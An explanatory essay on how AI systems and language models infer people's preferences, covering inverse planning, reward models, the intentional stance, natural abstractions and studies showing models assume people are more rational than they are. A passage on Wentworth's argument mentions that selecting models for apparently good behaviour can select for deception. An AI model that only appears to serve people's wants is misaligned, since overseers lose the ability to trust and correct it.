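# Do AI systems that model people attribute stable preferences to them, and do those attributions hold in unfamiliar situations?

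## What does it mean for an AI to attribute preferences to a person?

A predictive system attributes preferences to a person when it represents them as ranking some outcomes above others. Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and psychologists study how people infer one another's goals from their movements. AI systems face the same task when they recommend a film or guess which of two answers a user will like better.

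Suppose an assistant program has booked one woman's travel for two years. Its record of several hundred choices shows that she takes trains over flights, pays extra for a quiet carriage and never leaves before seven in the morning. One night a storm strands her in an unfamiliar town with a dead phone, and the program can either hold the last hotel room for her or book her onto a night bus that would get her to her morning appointment. The record contains no choice like this. The program could still treat her past bookings as evidence of what she wants, estimate how much she wants each thing, and use those estimates to predict which option she would pick.

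It is easy to run together four questions about such a program:

1. Does it represent her as wanting things, or does it only store patterns in her bookings?
2. Are the wants it attributes to her the ones she has?
3. Do the attributions stay right in situations unlike the ones it learned from?
4. Does it act on them?

A yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. The rule "cheapest train after seven" might predict most of the woman's bookings without representing anything she wants. A system can also predict well and get the wants wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Good predictions can also fail in new situations. The woman may avoid early trains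 because she likes her sleep or because she takes a child to school. Both explanations fit every booking, but only the first is a reason for her to avoid the night bus. Finally, knowing what someone wants doesn't mean acting in their interest, since a fraudster can use that knowledge against his victim.

### Preferences, utilities and planners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "someone prefers X to Y". Whether a preference is also a state of mind is disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, but economists have largely not followed him. If preferences are states of mind, a system could have a perfect record of a person's choices and still be wrong about her preferences.

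A utility function (machine-learning researchers usually say "reward function") gives each outcome a number, higher for what the person prefers. Not every set of preferences can be represented this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem in the 1940s that lists conditions under which a single utility function can represent someone's preferences. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training AI from human feedback, warns that the comparisons people supply for such training break essentially all of these conditions. A system that attributes a utility function to someone may therefore attribute more orderly preferences to her than she has.

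A utility function predicts behaviour only when combined with a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the utility function into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and proved that observed behaviour does not uniquely determine which planner and reward function produced it.

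The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in a system's training data. The travel assistant's training data includes many weekday train trips but no storms. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated assistant gives a 70% chance that she will pay for the quiet carriage on each of a hundred trips, she will pay on about seventy of them. A system can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a program that gives every stranger a 50% chance of preferring coffee to tea is well calibrated in a town where half the people do. Calibration is always measured over some set of situations, so an assistant that is well calibrated on its training distribution may not be on the night of the storm.

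The preferences an AI attributes to a person are separate from what the AI itself wants, if it wants anything. A detective can know that a suspect wants money without wanting it himself. The forum essay *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is about an AI's own preferences. It compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which responds more to the trainer's food but is less inclined to help when there is spilled food nearby.

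*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system for learning from human feedback that used separate neural networks to attribute preferences and to act on them. The first network predicted which of two short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game a person would prefer. The second chose the robot's or player's actions and was trained to produce behaviour that the first scored highly. A designer could have trained the second network to get the lowest possible scores instead, and the first network's attributions would have stayed the same.

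### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out a standard account of how an observer gets from actions to wants. The observer starts with a model of how someone with given beliefs and goals would choose, and runs it backwards, from the choices to the beliefs and goals. The backward step is Bayes' rule:

P(want, given action) ∝ P(action, given want) × P(want)

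The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(want), the prior, is how probable the want seemed before the action. P(action, given want) is how probable the action would be for someone who had that want, and here the observer needs an assumption about the planner. Perfect rationality is a poor choice, because a single slip by the person would rule out the truth for good. The usual assumption is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. In its commonest form, known as Boltzmann rationality,

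P(action) ∝ exp(b × utility of the action)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the exponential. Suppose an observer assumes only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and otherwise builds in as little as possible. The exponential rule follows, with a wider margin giving a lower b.

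For example, suppose someone walks past a nearby tea stall to a coffee stall further away. Her favourite drink is worth 2 to her, the other drink is worth 0, and the extra walk subtracts 1. Let b = 1, and suppose the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee.

| | Utility of walking on to coffee | Utility of stopping for tea | Probability of walking on |
|---|---|---|---|
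| If she prefers coffee | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 |
| If she prefers tea | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) ≈ 0.05 |

Since the prior is even, the posterior probability (the probability after the observation) that she prefers coffee is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

If she had stopped for tea, the observer would have learned less. A tea lover stops with probability 0.95, but a coffee lover also stops with probability 0.27, to save the walk, so the posterior for "prefers tea" is only 0.78. The inference also depends on how reliably the observer assumes she chooses. An observer who took her for a careless chooser, with b = 0.2, would put the probability that she prefers coffee at only 0.61 after seeing the same walk past the tea stall.

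People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. When a solid wall blocked the direct route, a dot going round it could have been heading for goal A or goal B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Like the tea stall, the gap was an easier option that the agent declined.

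The observer can then predict what the person will do next by working out what someone with each possible want would do and averaging the answers, weighted by the posterior. If the two stalls are now side by side, so that neither needs a walk, a coffee lover buys coffee with probability 0.88 and a tea lover with probability 0.12, and the weighted average is about 0.83. The travel assistant could treat the night bus in the same way. But the 0.83 depends on the assumption that coffee is still worth 2 to her in the new place, which the calculation cannot check. Baker and colleagues present prediction in novel situations as one use of the method, but their prediction experiment kept the maze and the goals constant, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations.

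The inference also depends on which options the observer thinks the person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that when nobody has listed these options, the observer has to guess them and may guess wrong. If the woman never noticed the tea stall, her walk is much weaker evidence of whether she likes tea.

The preferences a model attributes to a person also depend on the kind of noise it assumes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand and moved on to something else. A model that allows only one fixed goal plus noise has to treat her turn as erratic. Noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives loss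 aversion and framing effects as examples, and argues that noise alone cannot account for them. An observer who sees the smoker light up every day, and allows only for random mistakes, will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

### The same rule in preference models

A preference model, or reward model, is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Its usual formula dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The model gives each output a score r, and

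P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the noisily rational choice rule with two options and b = 1. The coffee lover's 0.73 is the Bradley–Terry probability for scores of 1 and 0, and the tea lover's 0.05 is the probability for scores of −1 and 2. Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off, each with its own set of options. Economists call the two-option case the binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

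Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards. A preference model can learn from pairwise choices alone that people like one answer better than another, but not whether they think either answer is good.

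The observer at the stalls kept both hypotheses, at 0.94 and 0.06, but training a preference model usually keeps only the one fit that makes the recorded choices most probable. The resulting model still gives probabilities for individual choices, but it doesn't represent uncertainty about what people want. Christiano and colleagues recovered some of that uncertainty by training several predictors on different samples of the comparisons and looking at where they disagreed, a method they called crude.

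Two other adjustments affected what the model attributed to people. The model included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because raters make occasional errors no matter how obvious the better clip is. This caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%. Pairs of clips that raters marked as impossible to compare were excluded from the data, so the network learned about human preferences only from cases where people felt able to judge.

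*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not claim that human values are really a single number. Developers commonly fit such models to pooled comparisons from many raters, so the "person" to whom the model attributes preferences is a composite who may match no actual rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a model fitted this way can act as a hidden rule for weighing one group's preferences against another's.

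### Explicit and implicit attributions

A preference model makes its attributions explicit. It gives each of two answers a score, and anyone can compare the scores with what people go on to choose. But the attributions take this form because the model is designed to output scores. It will score any text, including text about which nobody has a preference, so the existence of a score is not evidence that anyone has a preference.

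A general predictor, such as a language model that has learned to continue text, has no separate output for a person's preferences. It may correctly predict that a character in a story will walk past the tea stall, but if it attributes a preference for coffee to her, it does so implicitly, somewhere in the computation that produces the next word. Researchers have to find that out by experiment. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of test. In forward modelling, they gave language models a choice between gambles and asked which one a person would pick. In inverse modelling, they gave the models a person's choice and asked what she wanted. In these tests, the answers best fit the assumption that people are more rational than they really are. That assumption is an estimate of the planner that the models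 attribute to people. It describes how the models behave on the questions they were given, but doesn't show that one stable picture of the person lies behind all the answers.

Some methods fall in between. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model directly on human comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this replaces the separate preference model with a difference in reward that is implicit in the language model. Developers commonly train chat assistants first to predict text by and about millions of people, then tune them on raters' comparisons. The first stage may give a model a detailed picture of what a particular user wants, but the second rewards it for what raters tended to choose, and the training does not ensure that the two agree.

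## Why would a system trained to predict people represent them as wanting things?

If a language model represents people as wanting things, it probably does so because this helps it predict. Wants might help because they compactly describe what people do.

On Monday the woman from the coffee stall walks past the tea stall. On Tuesday she puts coins in a vending machine, on Wednesday she asks a flight attendant for a cup, and on Thursday she finds the jar at home empty and goes to the shop. These movements have almost nothing in common, so a list of them would need a new entry for every setting and wouldn't help predict what she does on Friday, when she finds a kettle and some sachets in a hotel room. Knowing that she wants coffee helps predict what she does on all five days, given some general knowledge of how people get what they want.

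One can measure the saving in bits. Recording an event takes about log₂(1/p) bits if the model gave it probability p, so better predictions make shorter records. Suppose she chooses between coffee and tea 200 times at stalls that are equally close, and buys coffee 88% of the time, as the coffee lover in the earlier example would. A model without information about her preference gives each drink a probability of 0.5 and needs 1 bit per choice, or 200 bits in total. A model that gives coffee a probability of 0.88 needs an average of about 0.53 bits per choice, or 106 bits in total. If stating her preference takes 30 bits, the second model has a net saving of about 64 bits.

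At those two stalls, though, "she buys coffee 88% of the time" predicts just as well as "she wants coffee" and takes no more bits to state. Representing the want saves space only over many settings. If she has a different coffee habit in each of ten settings, and each habit takes 30 bits to state, the habits take 300 bits and the want takes 30. The want also needs a planner to turn it into actions. The planner may take up a lot of space, but roughly the same one will work for everyone. Representing wants could therefore help a language model a lot, since it predicts text by and about millions of people in every kind of setting, but it would do little for a program that predicts one traveller's train bookings.

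### The intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) made a version of this argument about how people understand each other. He says that someone takes the intentional stance when they predict a system's behavior by assuming it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) counts any object that people can usefully predict this way as an intentional system. Predicting a person from physics alone would in principle be more accurate, but it would take an absurd amount of calculation. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, but nobody could do it by tracing the photons from the brick to his eye and the neurotransmitters from there to his muscles.

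Dennett's account of patterns offers one way to judge whether the wants are real or only a convenient fiction. He proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found it. His example is a frame of 900 dots in which black bars alternate with white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, stating the rule for the bars and then naming the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even an efficient code needs about 730 bits on top of the rule, so the pattern is still real but leaves most of the detail unexplained. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing.

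He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. Some arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so one could play chess. Someone who applied the rule to every cell would predict this arrangement perfectly, but would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who saw that it was playing chess and trying to win could work out its likely next move in her head, even though no single cell is trying to win and winning isn't part of the rule. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly.

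The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains matching structures. Dennett, by contrast, thinks an orderly pattern of behaviour can come from many small processes, none of which has that order itself. If he is right, an AI system that attributes a want for coffee to the woman could be correct even if no part of her brain corresponds to that want. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, extends the idea to learning, arguing that people build their models of the world by extracting such patterns from what they sense.

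The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has turned this into a test for which preferences to attribute. He calls a preference "competent" if treating someone as having it predicts her actions reliably across a wide range of contexts. For example, a man has a competent preference for two bananas over one if he chooses two almost whenever he has the choice. The preference is incompetent if his choice depends on how someone words the question, or on which of two arguments he read first, and the preference explains nothing else he does, even if he sincerely claims to have it. One measure Steiner suggests is the number of bits that a model of the person saves in prediction minus the number needed to state the model, which was 64 for the model of the coffee drinker.

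The shortest accurate model of a person might not mention wants at all, so Steiner considers only models structured as agents, though he admits he can't fully define that structure. The models must also include human limits. Otherwise they could imply that everyone wants cancer to continue, since some physically possible sequence of actions would cure it and nobody takes it. A preference that someone pursues competently isn't necessarily important to them, because people can be very consistent about trivial things and muddled about what they care about most. Steiner compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which predicts well only within a certain range of conditions. On this account, a preference that predicts someone's behavior well in daily life could fail to predict it in a crisis.

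### Wentworth's argument

Dennett and Steiner describe what makes it useful to attribute wants. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks whether ordinary training would produce a system that attributes them. He first considers a system that wouldn't need to, a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so it must contain those values in the same sense that the people do. But someone who wanted to know what the people value would need a way to pick their values out of the molecules, which Wentworth calls an embedding, and the simulation doesn't include one. He concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to define human values.

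The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar case as an objection to Dennett, about an extraterrestrial who can compute all the physical causes and effects around it. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's view that anyone who never takes the intentional stance misses something real, however good their physics. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more exact version of this idea, in which a physical system has a pattern, in the full sense, when a short program can interpret the system as having it. By that standard, the values in a molecule-level simulation might take a very long program to find.

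Wentworth points out that the same problem arises for trees. A molecule-level model of a forest contains trees but doesn't label them. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a simple internal sign for "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. He thinks this happens because real networks are far too small to track molecules and have to work with summaries. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has no predictable effect a mile away, because random disturbances in between wipe out its influence. Some other facts about the tree still matter at that distance. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps those facts and drops the rest, and it is much the same whichever distant thing one wants to predict, so many different learners should arrive at it.

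Wentworth argues that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so that abstraction may include values. He responds to the objection that human values are a jumble of instincts that happened to help our ancestors reproduce by noting that trees are also a jumble produced by evolution, and networks learn "tree" anyway. In 2020 he estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would form a simple embedding of human values.

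The rest of the argument is about training such a system further on data about what people want. This data is always an imperfect stand-in for people's values, because raters make mistakes and reward answers that only look good. If a system starts out with a simple representation of human values, using it might be the easiest way to score well. For this to work, the data has to be good enough to favour that representation, but so noisy that the system never learns to predict the raters' errors instead. Wentworth says there may be no such middle ground. If the system does start with a simple representation, he put the chance that this step succeeds at 10 to 20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7 to 14%, and his figure for the whole path was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

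These are one researcher's guesses from before the first chat assistants, and the 70% figure is based mainly on an analogy with trees. Experiments on what language models assume about people are better evidence for or against it.

### Natural latents and alien concepts

In later work Wentworth tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are things a model infers and doesn't observe. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, determine hers? Her variable has to meet two conditions:

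- Mediation: once you know the variable, one observation tells you nothing more about another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from any one of the observations alone.

Temperature is their standard example. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two distant portions of it. Once you know it, the details of one portion don't help you predict the details of the other.

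In outline, the proof is that Bob's variables must also account for everything that connects the observations, so any information the observations share has to pass through his variables. Alice's variable is information the observations share, so Bob's variables determine it. Conversely, Bob's variables are guaranteed to determine Alice's only if each observation alone determines hers, because Bob could use either observation as his latent variable.

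The woman's liking for coffee doesn't quite meet either condition. It doesn't explain every connection between what she drinks at home and what she drinks abroad, since a tight budget could also connect the two records. Nor is either record quite enough to reveal it, since a few purchases don't reveal a preference for certain. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results survive small errors of this kind, but they also warn that a natural latent does not always exist, and they don't show that human values are one. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples and very rarely treating "friendship" or "goodness".

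This theorem also doesn't prove the claim about simple embeddings. It guarantees that Bob's variables determine Alice's, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. For example, Bob could be the molecule-level simulation. The state of every molecule determines the temperature and might determine what everyone wants, but the wants would be as hard to find as before. To get a simple embedding, Wentworth still needs the argument that limited systems have to summarise.

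AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's summaries would match ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to natural abstraction, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right about it. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find an AI with a distinct concept of electrons, but he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", which an AI that never experiences effort may have no use for. He thinks human values depend heavily on concepts like this.

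A commenter in the same discussion replied that anyone who predicts people has to model their inner workings. To predict which students will give up on a hard problem, even an AI that feels no effort needs some idea of what students find hard. This reply seems good where the training data contains many students giving up. It is weaker for rare situations, where an AI's idea of effort could differ from the human one without causing many wrong predictions.

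### Could habits and roles predict as well?

Predicting what people will do in daily life often doesn't seem to require knowing what they want. For example, you can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where he is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) describes a prediction system built on this idea. A language model is given someone's moves in a simple grid game and writes many short programs that might have produced them. The system then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, much as inverse planning weights possible wants, and uses them to predict the next move. It predicted human players more accurately than a system based on inverse planning, and about as well as other people did.

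But the researchers had asked the players to act out set routines, such as moving in an L-shape, which favours a method that looks for routines. Human predictors were still much better on some tasks, including one where the player's goal was to move all the pink blocks to a corner.

A second test gave less support for modelling wants. Jha and colleagues predicted which of 19 tools an AI agent would use next as it did chores in a simulated household, such as tidying away toys. The short programs still beat inverse planning, even though the chores had goals. But forcing the programs into a rigid sequence of states made them significantly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. Some of the successful programs also resembled descriptions of wants. One that amounts to "find the toys, wherever they are, and put them on chairs" specifies an outcome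 but not the movements needed to reach it. It doesn't include the reason for putting toys on chairs, which matters for predicting what the agent will do when there are no chairs.

A system might also predict people from their social roles instead of their wants. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that people understand one another partly through roles and the rules attached to them, as well as through beliefs and desires. Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger tested the effect of roles on readers in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*. As they read, people formed expectations about what a cashier or a doctor would do and know, and they were more likely to misremember events that broke those expectations. A system trained to predict people would surely learn roles too, but Jara-Ettinger and Dunham use roles to explain only behaviour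 that rules constrain, and use beliefs and desires to explain the rest. Knowing that someone is a cashier helps you predict what she does at the till, but not what she does with her savings.

So the compression argument doesn't show that a predictor would represent everything people do as the pursuit of wants. It would probably use a mixture, with habits and roles covering most ordinary behaviour because they are simple to represent and usually right. The travel assistant can predict a normal week from the woman's habits, but she has no habit for being stranded in a storm, so in that unfamiliar situation it would need a representation of what she wants. If most of its training data was normal weeks, it has had little pressure to learn one.

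### What people want and what they say they want

People also talk about their values constantly, and a system trained on text will learn what they say. It may well learn several versions, because different groups say different things. If developers then train it further on people's statements or ratings, one of these versions may fit the new data better than people's actual values do. Wentworth accepted this objection when a reader raised it, and said it was basically where his 10 to 20% figure came from.

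This is an objection to the second half of his argument, about which representation further training would pick out. The difference between words and actions may even support the first half. A smoker says he wants to quit and then buys cigarettes. A system that has to predict both what he says and what he buys can't do it with one list of values, so it would help to represent the wants he states separately from the ones he acts on. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggested that a predictor would also benefit from representing what people are trying and failing to express. It is easier to predict the mistakes students will make on a maths problem if you know the right answer.

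The analogy assumes there is a right answer. Another participant in that discussion doubted this, arguing that neither what people claim to want nor what they would want on reflection forms a consistent whole that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances. If so, a predictor could represent both accurately and there would still be no fact about which one the person really wants.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

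Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of whether something is pursuing a goal can be objective. They start from other researchers' definition, under which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that it moves as one would expect if it were trying to reach it. But the mouse's path may not show which goal it has, because it may take the same path whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random fits the goal as well as anything else. With two mice that respond to each other, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

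Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about whether an AI represents people's wants, because Rajcic and Søgaard compared weights across many networks to find each network's own task. The question here is whether a single network's activity encodes what it has inferred about someone else.

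Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is harder to dismiss, but the compression argument can still hold, because it requires only that attributing wants improves prediction. They grant that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals, and they say they are open to treating measures of goals as useful heuristics if researchers are clear about the assumptions. Dennett would accept that the observer has some choice about which pattern to use, but he points out that some patterns are still better than others, and that nobody has got rich by betting on the ones astrologers see.

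On this argument, good prediction does not always lead to one correct list of a person's wants. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over many years and treat their errors as noise, but Brown expects her to take her own life and Jones does not. Dennett thinks even the outcome need not settle who understood her better, since each has been wrong on other occasions. Two AI systems could likewise predict everyday behaviour equally well but make opposite predictions in the case that matters most.

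### From knowing to acting

Representing what people want doesn't give a system a reason to do it. The commenter who expected AIs to represent human values explicitly also saw little reason to think that those representations would shape the AI's own values in a way people would like. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this, since he doubts that current methods can robustly make an AI pursue a chosen goal, even when it has a usable concept of that goal. Wentworth answered that they probably didn't disagree much about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

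It helps developers if a system already represents what people want, because they can try to make it act on that representation. Wentworth hopes researchers could find the representation inside the network and connect it to whatever the system uses to choose its actions. But he thinks nobody knows what kind of thing to look for, so researchers might not recognise a representation of human values even if they saw one.

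Developers could instead keep training systems and retain the ones that behave well. The failure Wentworth most expected from this is deception, which need not be deliberate. If people keep whichever systems seem to do what they want, they select for that appearance, whether or not it is accurate. A system with an accurate picture of people's wants would be better both at serving those wants and at appearing to. Wentworth concedes that if his hopeful scenario came about, nobody could be sure that it had.

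## What do language models assume when they infer what people want?

Language models' assumptions about how people turn wants into actions are implicit, so researchers have to infer them from the models' answers. Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt, testing five models from 2024.

### Predicting gambles

The forward test used 9,831 choices between two gambles, and at least 15 people had faced each choice. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $11. The second gamble has the higher expected value, meaning the average payout over many plays (0.5 × $11 = $5.50). The models predicted which gamble a person would pick, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

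The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Correlation with picking the higher expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, straight away | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | 0.76 | 0.58 |
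| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value about 97% of the time. All five models' predictions followed expected value more closely than they followed people's actual choices.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers followed expected value less closely, but they didn't reproduce people's biases either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers GPT-4-Turbo gave without such reasoning. In the theory that fitted best, the model mostly weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, as if a 1% chance were worth as much as a 99% chance. People make different mistakes, such as giving unlikely outcomes too much weight.

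The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. When reasoning step by step, the models predicted one gamble or the other, while the data on people were proportions, such as 60% choosing the first gamble, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would fall short of a correlation of 1. But when Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o matched people no better (0.58) and still followed expected value (0.85). The prompts also described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which may have pushed the models towards expected value.

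Maximizing expected value is also only one standard of rationality. Someone who takes the certain $5 over the 50% chance of $11 may be bad at arithmetic, or she may care more about the first five dollars than about the next six. A model that predicts she will gamble is wrong about her planner in the first case and about her preferences in the second.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what a monkey would choose. It predicted less rational choices for the monkey, and these predictions matched people's real choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

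### Inferring tastes from choices

The inverse test uses an experiment that the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2017. Volunteers looked at 47 choices that someone had made between bags of coloured sweets. Every chosen bag contained one target colour, say black, and the volunteers ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked black sweets. A choice is strong evidence if the person took a single black sweet over a bag of four other colours, but it is no evidence if only one bag was on offer.

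The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the volunteers' ranking, compared with 0.65 without it. The volunteers' ranking and GPT-4o's step-by-step ranking were also close to that of an ideal observer who assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule (correlations of 0.98 and 0.95). In a second version, the bags contained electric shocks, so people were choosing the least bad option. GPT-4o's ranking then correlated 0.87 with the volunteers' and at most 0.74 with the ideal observer's. GPT-4o seems to reproduce some human habits of interpretation as well as the ideal observer's logic.

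Liu and colleagues conclude that language models interpret choices much as people do, and that both expect others to be more rational than they are. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people's predictions of one another's gambles are closer to expected value than their actual choices are. But nobody asked people to predict others' choices in these 9,831 gambles, so the data can't show whether people overrate one another as much as GPT-4o does. The 0.97 also measures only whether observers agreed with each other, not whether they inferred the chooser's real tastes correctly, so the model and the volunteers could both have been wrong.

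A ranking also doesn't show how rational the observer thinks the chooser is. At the coffee and tea stalls, an observer who thought the woman chose carelessly would learn much less from her actions than one who thought she chose reliably. But both would rank walking past the tea as stronger evidence of her tastes than stopping for it. So the evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes mainly from the gambles.

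### Do newer models make the same assumption?

The closest thing to a replication with models from 2025 uses a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) sets out the usual analysis. If everyone else guesses at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. Most people stop at 33 or 22, so a player who guesses close to 0 is acting as if the others reason much further than they do.

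*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models play games of this kind. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models overestimated how logically their opponents would play, whether they were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models.

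A low guess could come from memory, though, since 0 is the textbook solution. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that models mostly retrieve a depth of reasoning associated with the type of game, rather than working it out from the specific game. It also studied a repeated game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People put in less as the rounds go by, but models of every size kept their contributions up. The paper attributes this to the models not revising their beliefs about the other players.

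*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compares language models with human raters, a comparison that was missing from the work on gambles. Both predicted the health behaviour of people described in short scenarios. The models did about as well as the raters, and both sets of predictions differed from what people actually did. The paper suggests that much of the error comes from the difference between imagining an action and doing it, which would affect any observer.

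Further evidence comes from what newer models choose for themselves, though it is less direct. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and 2.6% of the time when it was lower. For GPT-4o, this kind of result would have been a good guide to its predictions about people, because its own choices followed expected value almost as closely (0.93) as its predictions did (0.94).

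Models are much less consistent in other choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on choices between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. Since a model can apparently be consistent when choosing between gambles but not between products, its own choices are a poor substitute for testing what it predicts people will choose.

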